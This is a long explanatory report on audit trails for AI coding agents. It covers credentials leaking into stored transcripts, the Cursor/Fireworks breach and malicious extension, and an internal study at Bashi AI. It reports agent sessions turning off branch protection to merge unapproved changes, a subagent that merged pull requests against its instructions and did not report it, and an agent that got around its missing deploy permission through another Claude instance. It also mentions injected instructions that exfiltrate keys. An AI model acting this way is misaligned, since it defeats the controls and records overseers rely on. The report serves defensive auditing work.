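Without the transcript from March 1, the company knows that one key leaked, but not whether the agent read others in the same session. Suppose the developer's account had access to 23 credentials: a cloud login, a GitHub token, an npm token, two private keys for connecting to servers, and six projects' `.env` files containing three keys each. A complete record showing that the agent read only one `.env` file would narrow the possible exposure to the three keys in that file.

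Replacing a credential involves more than issuing a new one. Someone has to find every program that uses the old key, update and test each one, and then cancel the old key. At an hour each, three replacements take a morning and 23 take about three working days. Any program that was missed stops working when the old key is cancelled, which is one reason companies put the job off.

Even so, replacing all 23 keys is the safe choice, because wasting an hour on a key that never leaked is much less harmful than leaving a thief with access that the company could not detect from its records. The Nx theft also shows that a stolen GitHub token can open private repositories, which may contain more keys that were never on the developer's laptop. The company would have to add these to its list.

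There is a precedent for acting on possible exposure. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored on its platform and advised affected users to replace their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes this as treating the configured credentials as potentially exposed.

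The company can replace its credentials in stages. It should cancel the abused cloud key immediately, even if that interrupts a service, and then replace the others, starting with those that could do the most damage. For each credential, it should also check the service's log for unfamiliar use, because replacing a key does not undo what a thief has already done with it.

Even a surviving transcript would clear the other 20 credentials only if the session ran no script that could have opened them.

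### Detecting misuse without the agent's log

A company can often detect a misused key without any record from the agent, because cloud providers, GitHub and other services keep their own logs of account activity. These logs are stored away from the developer's laptop, and they record the use of a stolen key whether an agent, a script or a person took it. They are usually more useful than the agent's transcript for detecting an intruder.

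They are less useful for finding out how the key leaked. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) examines five incidents and lists missing attribution as one of four kinds of failure. A login from an unfamiliar country may stand out, but an unwanted action by the agent on the developer's own laptop looks like the developer's work.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes researchers who recorded which programs had started each installation of a piece of code. They traced the installations to coding agents, including Claude and Codex. A company that keeps such records on its laptops could see that an agent had started a script, even if the agent's own log was gone.

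Logs can also arrive too late to stop a theft. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in Amazon's cloud, delivers entries after about five minutes. tl;dr sec reports a test scenario in which an automated attack could finish in less than a minute, so an alert based on the log might arrive after the data was stolen. The researcher behind the scenario therefore prefers decoy keys that waste an attacker's time.

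A decoy key, or canary token, gives no access to anything valuable and raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so an alarm is a strong sign that an unauthorized person has the key. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that researchers at the security company Dragos tested such decoys between July and November 2026. They sent about two million prompts containing unique decoys to widely used AI services, and third parties then used some of the decoy cloud keys. Dragos could detect this without access to the services' internal logs.

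Decoy credentials can also reveal a transfer before anyone uses them. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a researcher who put a fake key and password in a `.env` file and captured the network traffic of xAI's coding agent, Grok Build. The key and password appeared unaltered in the traffic as the agent uploaded the whole repository. The fake values made the leak easy to recognise, but the researcher needed the captured traffic to find them.

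A company could put a different decoy key in each project on each laptop, so that an alarm would show which folder the thief had copied. The alarm would not identify the session, and a thief who took only the real key would never trigger it. If the alarm sounds on April 15, the company knows that someone has copied one file but still has to decide whether to replace the credentials in all the others.

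## The Cursor breach of October 2026: when stored transcripts hold the keys

An investigator can use a transcript to see which key an agent read, but the transcript may also contain the key itself. In October 2026, an attacker stole a collection of stored transcripts, found working credentials in them, and used those credentials to get into services at Cursor, the company behind the code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, gives the fullest account.

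### From a shared store to Cursor's own tools

The attack began at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains AI models for other businesses. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a cloud storage bucket. The bucket held session transcripts, mostly from 2025, which Cursor calls coding agent traces. The transcripts came from sessions outside Cursor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor was allowed to train models on them.

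According to Cursor, the attack went as follows:

1. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy data from the bucket.
2. A small number of the transcripts contained credentials that nobody had redacted. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor uses.
3. From those services, the attacker reached archived source code, customer support data and emails, usage figures, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
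4. On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace.

The Fireworks key could read the bucket but not change anything in it. This usually limits the damage a thief can do, but here reading was enough because the data contained other keys.

Cursor says the bucket held transcripts from fewer than 0.05% of users (500 per million), and that less than 0.01% of customers (100 per million) had API credentials exposed. It does not give the total number of users or customers. The breach did not affect customers' code repositories, the Cursor app or its official updates.

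Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, and the company cancelled the Fireworks key and began replacing its own credentials. According to Cursor, this came before the malicious extension. If that order is correct, the attacker still had at least one working credential during the cleanup.

### Eleven hours in the extension marketplace

According to Cursor's first notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the malicious extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on October 29. It used the identifier of Anthropic's real extension, so a developer could receive it as an ordinary update. The attacker had put it on the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace. It was never on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, or on Microsoft's own marketplace.

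The extension tried to give the attacker lasting access to the developer's computer. It added the attacker's key for SSH, a standard method of remote login, then tried to turn on remote login and connect the computer to the attacker's server. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the extension also gathered information about the computer. Errors in the code and missing administrator rights limited the attempt on most Windows and macOS computers.

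At most 5,000 users received the extension. Cursor based this upper limit on requests for particular cached versions, and it has not said how many people installed the extension or how many of the backdoors worked. Uninstalling the extension does not remove the backdoor. The security company Sophos advises affected organisations to delete the attacker's SSH key and replace every credential the machine could reach. An agent's transcript would hardly help them narrow down which credentials to replace, because the extension ran its own code without a request from the model.

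### What remains unclear

Fireworks had two breaches in October, and neither company has said publicly which one exposed Cursor's key. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on October 6. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider on October 23 and reached Fireworks' development machines the next day. Someone had at least 23 days to cancel the key before the malicious extension appeared if it leaked in the first breach, or about five if it leaked in the second. Cursor does not say when the transcripts were copied or when it discovered the intruder.

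It is also unclear whose credentials opened Cursor's services. The update describes customers' API credentials and then says the attacker started "with those credentials", but a customer's key would not normally open a tool that Cursor's staff use. Some of the transcripts may have come from Cursor's employees.

Responsibility is also divided. Cursor says Fireworks exposed the key, but acknowledges that it stored and shared the data and issued the credentials. Other Fireworks customers had similar trouble. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off an alert (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

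### How a key gets into a transcript

When an agent reads a key from a file or types it into a command, the key enters the conversation and therefore the transcript.

Programs can also print a key that the agent never asked for. Developers often add lines that print a program's internal values to help find bugs. A key printed on a developer's own screen may go no further. But when an agent runs the program, the harness captures the output and adds it to the conversation, so the key reaches both the model provider and the stored transcript.

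Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that this is the most common careless leak in agent skills. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, then ran the suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials. Three reviewers classified the results.

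They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked through carelessness. The researchers counted 1,371 vulnerabilities, of which 1,007 (73.5%) were credentials in printed output. In the isolated environment, they could exploit the leaks in 466 of the 520 skills, usually during routine use.

The 1,007 is a count of vulnerabilities, not skills, so a skill that prints keys in several places can add several to the total. The tests used fake credentials, so they show what the skills would expose but not how many real keys have leaked. Even so, a company cannot rely on scanning its skills' code alone, because in 76.3% of the cases the researchers had to read the written instructions and the code together to find the leak.

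### Secrets saved with "Don't ask again"

Like transcripts, saved approvals can contain keys. On November 5, 2026, Apiiro published its count of the secrets that Claude Code's saved approvals had exposed on GitHub. Press reports give different totals, mainly because some of them present a count of files as a count of secrets. InfoQ, for example, gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in local settings files, while *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (IT Post, 2026) and *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) give 1,122 as the number of files that contained at least one secret.

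| Number | What Apiiro counted |
|---|---|
| 104,185 | Public copies of the local settings file |
| 1,122 | Copies with at least one secret |
| 1,379 | Secrets in those copies |
| 1,160 | Further secrets in older versions, shared settings and published transcripts |
| 2,539 | Secrets in total |
| 1,994 | Repositories that contained them |

The arithmetic supports the second reading. Adding 1,160 to 1,379 gives Apiiro's total of 2,539, while adding it to 1,122 gives only 2,282.

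About 1.1% of the settings files therefore contained a secret. The risk rises with use, because each saved approval makes the file longer. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files over 8 KB held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Of the 1,379 secrets in the files, Blanco counts 501 that could open a database without any further step. Apiiro did not test the credentials, so some may no longer work.

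Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. For a command like `npm test`, Anthropic shows a prompt that offers to save a general pattern instead, which contains no secret. But according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), Claude Code often saves the exact command.

Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about how the settings files reached GitHub. Apiiro says Claude Code often commits the file without user action. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said people had created the files and checked them in by hand. Claude Code adds the file to the developer's personal list of files for git to ignore, but that list is not copied with the project to other computers. A user reported the problem in August 2025, but Anthropic's system automatically closed that report and later ones after 60 days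 without activity. Cherny now says the team is looking for ways to prevent the leaks and may build a scanner for secrets into the product.

The files can also leak through other channels. The security company Lakera found credentials from saved approvals in publicly released software packages, according to the bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*.

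### Five remedies and what they cost an investigator

Suppose again that an agent prints a `.env` file with three keys on March 1, and that the company notices on April 15 that one of them has been abused. The investigator would have a different record under each remedy.

| Remedy | What the record holds of a printed key | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | A mark such as `[REDACTED]` | Often, which key the agent read |
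| Scanning after storage | The key, until a scan removes it | The unaltered original |
| Fingerprint | A code calculated from the key | The value, but not the ability to search for it |
| Keeping the key out of the agent's sight | The key's name | Little, if the company also logs each use |
| Shorter retention | The key, until the deadline | The whole session after the deadline |

#### Redaction at capture

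With redaction at capture, the harness masks a secret before writing the transcript, so the file never contains it. This could have stopped the Cursor attack at its second step. If the mask keeps the variable name, as in `STRIPE_KEY=[REDACTED]`, investigators can still see which key the agent read.

But the software has to recognise the secret first. Many API keys begin with a fixed prefix, such as `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud, while a database password can be any string of characters. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the secrets that Apiiro found. TechSpot divides this by about 1,100 to get close to one in five. If the 215 are individual secrets from the settings files, the correct total is 1,379 and the share is about 16%.

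Redaction can also miss whole files. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes technical notes, describes an example in Hermes, an open-source agent. Hermes's export function excluded the obvious places for secrets, including `.env` files and transcripts, but included error reports that contained complete requests to the model provider and the key that authorised them.

#### Scanning after storage

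Cursor's main technical response was to scan stored data for secrets. It added scanning to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data. A company can repeat such a scan whenever its detection rules improve, and each hit gives it a chance to cancel a key before someone steals it. However, the key remains in the record until the scan runs, and the scan cannot reach copies the company has already shared. Removing a key also changes the record, so the company needs to log what the scan removed and when. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell the cleanup from tampering.

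#### A fingerprint in place of the key

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. If the harness wrote a fingerprint wherever a key appeared, then on April 15 the investigator could calculate the fingerprint of the abused cloud key and search for it. A match would lead to the March 1 session. Further searches would show which of the developer's other credentials had appeared in the records.

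Simple fingerprints do not protect weak passwords, because a thief can calculate the fingerprints of many guesses and look for a match. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. At ten billion guesses a second, a thief could try them all in about 21 seconds. A random key of 32 upper- and lower-case letters and digits has about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possibilities, far too many to try.

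A keyed fingerprint solves this problem:

fingerprint = HMAC(k, secret)

HMAC is a standard function that combines the secret with a second key, *k*, which the company stores separately from the records. A thief who has the records but not *k* cannot test guesses. An investigator also needs *k*, so the company has to keep it safe for as long as it keeps the fingerprints.

Like redaction, fingerprinting depends on recognising the secret. It also fails if a program prints the key in an altered form, such as Base64 encoding, because the altered text has a different fingerprint.

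#### Keeping the key out of sight

An agent cannot put a key into a transcript if it never receives the key. *TrapDoor*, from the security vendor Prismor, describes a method for Claude Code in which the model writes a placeholder, such as `@@SECRET:stripe_key@@`. A script on the developer's machine replaces the placeholder with the real key just before the command runs, then filters the output so neither the model nor the log receives the real value.

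The resulting record is useful to an investigator because the placeholder identifies the key and the command shows how the agent used it. But hiding a key does not prevent its misuse. If a hidden instruction led the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker's web address, the script would insert the real key and the command would send it to the attacker. To prevent that, the script would also have to check where each key is allowed to go.

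A simpler way to hide secrets from an agent is to block it from opening certain files. According to Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk*, Claude Code enforces such a rule even when the developer has turned off permission prompts, but the rule applies only to the tool it names.

#### Shorter retention

Shorter retention is the easiest remedy to apply and the only one that doesn't require recognising or locating secrets. If Cursor had deleted the shared transcripts after six months, those from 2025 would have been gone by the end of June 2026, over three months before Fireworks discovered its first breach. But deletion also makes investigation much harder, because it removes the harmless parts of the session along with the keys.

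Replacing credentials regularly makes old transcripts less dangerous, even if the transcripts are kept. At least some of the credentials in Cursor's transcripts still worked when the attacker tried them. If those had expired, the attacker would have had the developers' conversations but no way into Cursor's services.

### Keeping enough without keeping too much

The detailed records that made the breach possible also helped Cursor respond to it. Where the attacker had obtained a team's credentials, Cursor emailed the team's administrators a list of keys to replace and asked the services that had issued those keys to cancel them. If the transcripts had been fully redacted, Cursor could not have used them to make that list, but it would not have needed one because the transcripts would have contained no keys to steal.

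Notion, which makes workplace software, also had transcripts at Fireworks. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says these did not contain tool call results, and most did not identify the author or workspace. The thieves therefore got less. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into a chat, and gave them access to the exposed data so they could check.

Notion's response also shows the risk of deleting records quickly. It deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4, when it believed no customer data was involved. Two days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data. Notion had to use a dataset that Fireworks supplied on November 8 to establish what the attackers had taken. If Fireworks had kept no copy either, Notion might not have been able to tell its customers what was exposed.

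Developers have their own reasons to want less recorded. A full transcript contains their questions, mistakes and abandoned ideas, with the time of each, and a manager could use it to compare how fast people work. The chats that Notion lost were at Fireworks for a feature called Insights, which sorts conversations to show customers how they use AI. Their leak created the same risk as a leak of transcripts kept to investigate thefts.

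Heavy monitoring could make the company's records less complete. A developer who doesn't want a manager to read every prompt might switch to a personal account or an API key, and the business exports from Anthropic and OpenAI leave out sessions that use API keys. Cursor's Privacy Mode gives developers a permitted way to keep their work private, and it kept their prompts and code out of this breach, but it also makes investigators rely more on the copy on the laptop.

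A company can reduce the conflict by restricting who may open a transcript, requiring a stated reason such as a suspected theft, and logging every access. These limits protect developers from casual surveillance, but they don't stop a thief who copies the whole store, so the company still needs to keep keys out of the transcripts.

Developers can also benefit from a good record. If an agent uses a developer's account to delete a database or send a key to a stranger, the transcript may be the developer's only evidence that the agent chose the command.

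## Who approved the change? Shared accounts at a fintech startup

An investigator who finds a harmful change in a company's code can look up whose account approved it. But at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, the account name did not show whether a person had made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) compared twelve weeks of the company's GitHub records with the transcripts of its coding agents. Manji, the company's technical lead, directed many of those agents.

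### Three people and many sessions

Bashi AI's software reads confidential financial documents, and prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents. The company was therefore preparing for SOC 2, an audit for which a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. As evidence, it chose a two-person rule. A change could enter the main or production branch only if someone other than its author had approved it and an automated check had passed. The company enforced the rule with GitHub's branch protection settings, which stop a change from being merged into a branch until it meets the conditions.

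The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. An orchestrator session tracked the work and ran the merges, and a project-management session reviewed pull requests and submitted approvals. Each of the other sessions handled one feature or data task, and any session could start subagents for single steps.

None of the agents had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection settings. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts.

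### Matching commands to approvals

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Of these, 229 had an agent marker, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Another 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, where agent sessions opened nearly all of the pull requests. Manji counts both groups as associated with agents, for a total of 657, or 84% of the merged pull requests.

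GitHub recorded the account, time and version for each approval. Manji searched about 2,240 session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then paired each command with the event that followed on GitHub. A hand check of 30 random pairs found one error. Claude Code had deleted the older transcripts under its 30-day limit, so the comparison starts on September 14.

Manji also determined whether each merge had met the two-person rule, instead of assuming that branch protection had worked. A merge passed only if the exact version merged had already received an approval from another account and a successful check. The table leaves out 63 automatic updates to outside code packages.

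| Period in 2026 | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 to September 27, when administrators could usually merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| September 28 to October 2, when the rule applied with exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| From October 3, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From October 3, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

### Approvals that sessions submitted

Of the 263 merges, 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account, so the merges alone don't prove that the control worked. In 57 of those 71, the change also had agent markers. GitHub showed one person checking another's work in these cases, although one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval.

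From September 28, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and a session submitted every approval. Most went through a script that first confirmed that all automated checks had passed. The account also made 317 merges in that period. For 262 of them, a session issued the merge command or ran one of the company's merge scripts.

The company intended to work this way. Manji made some of the decisions, which a session passed on, and left others to the sessions. Nobody recorded which were which, and Manji can no longer tell. A person may have decided on the 71 merges, but nobody can establish who did.

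The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but that does not prove that a person had read the code either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to post the review. Just after the study period, the same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fixed a problem first. GitHub treated both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix.

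### Approvals for an older version

If a change is altered after a reviewer approves it on GitHub, the reviewer may not have seen what goes into the product. Bashi AI set GitHub to cancel approvals on its protected branches when this happened. From September 28, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. A reviewer approved the final version of 83 of these 84 pull requests before the merge. The other, a production release, was approved five hours after the merge.

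Working branches had no such protection. Agents had built a redesign as a chain of eight pull requests, each based on the one before, and an engineer had approved all eight. On October 14, the orchestrator merged seven of them into one another, from the top of the chain down, with a single command that took 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in line, so six of the merges relied on approvals for an older version and happened before the automated check had started on the new one.

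The checks passed later, and the engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main branch. The merges didn't break the rule, which did not cover working branches. But GitHub attributes all seven to Manji, so an auditor would see the technical lead merging six changes on outdated approvals.

### Sessions that switched the protection off

Manji's login had permission to change the branch protection, so every session that used the login could change it too. On September 25, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that extension, and the session and its subagents merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From September 30, under a recorded emergency procedure, scripts turned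 enforcement off before each merge and back on afterwards.

Between September 28 and October 2, 17 merges into the main and production branches broke the rule. Thirteen received an approval afterwards and four never did.

Agents had made every protection change that Manji found in the transcripts. Someone could have made others on GitHub's website without leaving a transcript. GitHub's settings page shows only the current settings, and the company's plan did not include API access to the audit log. Without the transcripts, Manji would have had little evidence of the ten-second change beyond an unapproved merge.

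The company's own change log was not always reliable. On October 1, while enforcement was off, the merge script read the wrong status and recorded four changes as having passed the required check. Three had failed it, and the check had not started on the fourth.

Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents either. In August, a subagent merged two pull requests after being told to research a question and take no action. Manji learned of this from a routine query, not from the subagent's report.

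### What each record could show

The table follows a pull request that Manji's account approved and merged after September 28.

| Question | GitHub's record | Transcripts | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the change? | The account that opened it | The session that opened it | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Who reviewed it? | The approving account, time and version | The session's own review | What any person read |
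| Who decided to accept it? | No evidence | No reliable evidence | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Who submitted the approval? | Manji's account | The session | Nothing further |
| Who merged it? | Manji's account | The session or script | Who gave the instruction |

The transcripts record much of what GitHub omits, but not the decision to accept the change, which is what a two-person rule is meant to control. Someone investigating a key theft could have every transcript intact and still not know who authorised an action.

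### One account, several possible actors

An approval from Manji's account could have come from Manji or from an agent session using the account. The session could also have been following another agent's instructions, since sessions exchanged messages and started subagents.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent at the company that investigated outages but had no permission to deploy fixes. On its own initiative, it used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review caught it. If both agents had used an employee's account and the fix had gone through, the code's history would have named only the employee.

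Account names can mislead researchers too. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 pull requests from public projects. It classified an approver as an agent if GitHub listed the account as a bot or its name contained a word such as "claude". This gave 54 merges with an agent approver, but in 33 of them a person had reviewed the change and a bot had only carried out the merge. The method can also miss agents, and would probably count all 86 approvals from Manji's account as human. The finding that people hold almost all the authority to merge is therefore reliable only as a finding about whose accounts do the merging. Chung and Hassan warn that the logs do not show who made the decision.

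### Separate identities for agents

If an agent has its own account, the platform can at least distinguish its actions from a person's. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, entries for Copilot's actions show that an agent acted, who started the work and the session, if any. Only enterprise account owners can see these entries. Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude Tag, which lets teams give Claude tasks in Slack. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Claude has its own account in each connected system and opens pull requests under the name of the Claude GitHub App.

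Separate accounts also make better approval rules possible. When a developer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot is the author, so the developer could approve the change and appear to be an independent reviewer. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this approval does not count toward the required number of approvals. GitHub can apply this rule because it records that Copilot opened the pull request and who asked for it.

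Giving an agent its own account does not stop it from approving changes. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approvals count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and the approval comes from Copilot, not from a developer's account. Manji says that on GitHub, permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them. The paper proposes requiring an approval from someone on a list that contains only people, whose credentials no agent can use. Bashi AI has not tested this proposal.

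Borah notes in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* that an agent's identity shows who acted but not who authorised the action. GitHub's entries partly address this by naming the person who started the work, but that person may not have agreed to every step that followed.

### Labels on commits

Many agents also label their code by adding a line to the commit (a saved set of changes) that names them as co-author, but these labels are often missing. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of GitHub projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits. Developers can turn the labels off, tell the agent not to sign, or make the commits themselves. Some of these projects may also have set up an agent and never used it, so the figure does not measure concealment.

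*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a later count by the same group, found a smaller gap. Among projects with agent files, about 35% of older ones and 27% of those created after August 2025 had no sign of agent use in their commits. At Bashi AI, only 35% of the pull requests that Manji associated with agents had a marker. The transcripts support Manji's count of the rest, showing that sessions had opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests from Manji's account that Manji could check.

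A label is good evidence that an agent contributed to a commit. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) checked 399 commits that its rules had attributed to agents, mainly from such labels, and found only eight clear errors. But a missing label is weak evidence of who wrote the code.

Software cannot reliably identify agents' commits when labels are missing. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the labels from a collection of 7.8 million commits and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. About 6% of the recent commits they tested had originally been labelled as an agent's. When the best program flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only 33% of the time. It may have been right more often, because some of the commits counted as human could be unlabelled agent work.

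The detection programs relied mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A developer who shortened the message would therefore remove much of the evidence. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection can help choose commits for review but cannot replace a record made at the time.

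Even a complete set of labels would cover only the code, not who approved it or which keys the agent read.

### Old failures, made routine

Manji argues that agents "did not create new kinds of control failure". Companies had shared logins, unenforced rules and scripts that misread test results long before they used agents. A person could have merged seven pull requests in a minute with a short script. In Manji's view, agents made these old weaknesses matter more often.

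The first part of the argument is convincing, so companies can use familiar remedies such as separate accounts and tighter administrator rights. The evidence on frequency is weaker because Bashi AI created the repository in July 2026 and the study has no earlier period without agents for comparison. The 86 approvals in under three weeks show that delegation was routine, but they don't show how often a human team would have done the same.

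Agent sessions may also be harder to investigate than shared human logins. A human assistant who approved changes through a manager's account could later explain who gave the instruction, but an agent session leaves only its transcript, which may no longer exist.

### The limits of an inside study

The study covers three people and one repository, and full enforcement lasted two weeks, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies. The underlying problem would arise wherever agents approve changes through people's logins.

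Manji also directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. The company will not release the transcripts, so outsiders cannot check the matches. On the other hand, the findings are unflattering to Bashi AI, and an outsider would not normally have had access to both sets of records.

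The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so the study cannot show whether agents submitted any of the engineers' 259 approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet. Agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study period ended. The company plans to give the agents their own identity before the audit and to disclose the approvals they submitted.

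## What a usable audit trail would record

In most of the earlier cases, investigators had some record, but it lacked the detail they needed to answer their question. At Bashi AI, for example, GitHub recorded which account gave each approval but not who made the decision. The table lists the fields that would supply these missing details. Its example column uses an invented case of a coding agent running a Python script on a developer's laptop.

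| Field | Example | What an investigator could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 1, 10:03:58 UTC | Did the agent act before a stranger first used the key? |
| Session and parent session | 41-b, started by 41 | Where are the earlier hours of a session that continued in a new file? |
| Agent and model version, with skills | Agent 3.2, model 7, no skills | Which sessions had loaded a malicious skill such as Mitiga's? |
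| Person and account | R. Lee, account `rlee` | Did the developer act, or an agent on the developer's account? |
| Instruction and its source | Prompt from R. Lee; issue 212, from an outside account | Did the key leak through an attack or a mistake, and which remedy fits? |
| Tool call with arguments | `python3 check.py` | Did the command-line tool run tests or print a key? |
| Files read | `.env` | Did a script such as the one behind `npm test` open a key file? |
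| Network destination and volume | `files.example.net`, 1,840 bytes sent | Where did the data go, and could it have been the whole codebase? |
| Credential, by fingerprint | Codes for the three keys in `.env` | Which session handled the key that a thief later used? |
| Approval and how it was given | Standing rule: any Python command | Did a person, a rule or another agent accept the action? |
| Result | Finished without an error | Did the tests in the closing summary really run and pass? |
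| Code change | Commit `7f3a` | Which session wrote a line that carries no agent label? |

The harness can record what entered the conversation before a tool call and where each piece came from. It cannot determine which instruction caused the call, because the model takes in the whole conversation at once. In the example, the record would show that an outsider's bug report entered the conversation before the command was run.

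The record of an approval should show exactly what was approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company promises that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. Before one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the company's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, had issued none for that email. Zhao counts this as a violation because the company's rule required a permission that named the recipient and the attachment. Similarly, a coding agent's audit trail should record the exact command that a person approved or the exact rule that allowed it. Claude Code's `config` label identifies neither the command nor the rule.

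The harness can fill in most of these fields, but it does not detect which files a script opens or how much data the script sends, so those details have to come from another source.

### Inside the agent: hooks

Many harnesses support hooks, which can run a company's own program at set points in a session, such as before and after each tool call. Hooks can record the prompt, the session, the exact command and the result. Gryph, an open-source tool from the security company SafeDep, uses them to log activity from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and four other agents in one local database.

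SafeDep's *Gryph* (2026) marks access to files such as `.env` as sensitive and keeps events for 90 days by default, according to its documentation. A company that discovered a theft after 45 days would still have the log and could list the agents' reads of key files with a single command.

An accompanying post, SafeDep's *Gryph*, describes a developer who saw Claude Code read a `.env` file and then run a line of Python. The agent was working on a public GitHub issue, where a stranger could have planted instructions, but it was only checking whether a command needed certain settings. The developer complains of having "no record of it", then admits that Claude Code's own session files would have shown what happened. Gryph's main contribution is a quick search across several agents, which Claude Code's separate session files do not offer.

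Like the transcripts, Gryph's database is stored on the laptop under the developer's account. One command removes the hooks and all the data, and the documentation mentions no hash chain or signature. Gryph's export also leaves out sensitive events by default, so a security team that collected only this export would miss every read of a `.env` file.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Safedep/Gryph package* (2026) reports that Gryph's database kept text that an agent wrote to sensitive files at the default logging level, although SafeDep says that Gryph never stores the contents of such files. releasealert.dev's *safedep/gryph* lists the flaw as medium severity and says it affects only versions before 0.7.0.

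### Around the agent: the sandbox and the operating system

Software outside the harness can observe what a script does after the agent starts it. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, where a separate supervisor process checks its network connections. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the log records the program, its process number, the destination and whether the supervisor allowed the connection. If `check.py` contacted a server, OpenShell would log the attempt even though the model had never requested the connection. The supervisor keeps its log files in a separate filesystem from the agent's.

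NVIDIA's marketing describes a more complete record than its documentation does. *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026) says that OpenShell records every attempted connection "with full context", but *OCSF JSON Export* describes collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history", because the software drops log lines when its queue is full. OpenShell also keeps only three daily log files, so without an outside collector the connection of March 1 would be gone within days. The sample connection records contain no byte count, so they could show that the laptop had contacted a server, but not whether it had sent two kilobytes or an entire codebase.

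OpenShell's record of file access is weaker. Its documentation lists no event for an ordinary read of a permitted file. If the agent may read the project folder, a script could open the `.env` file there without leaving a line in the log. NVIDIA recommends OpenShell for "comprehensive agent activity auditing", partly because the operating system blocks forbidden paths, but blocking those paths does not record reads of permitted files.

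Docker's *Audit logs* describes a comparable record for sandboxes on developers' machines. Each time Docker checks a request against a policy, it logs the requester, the request and the decision.

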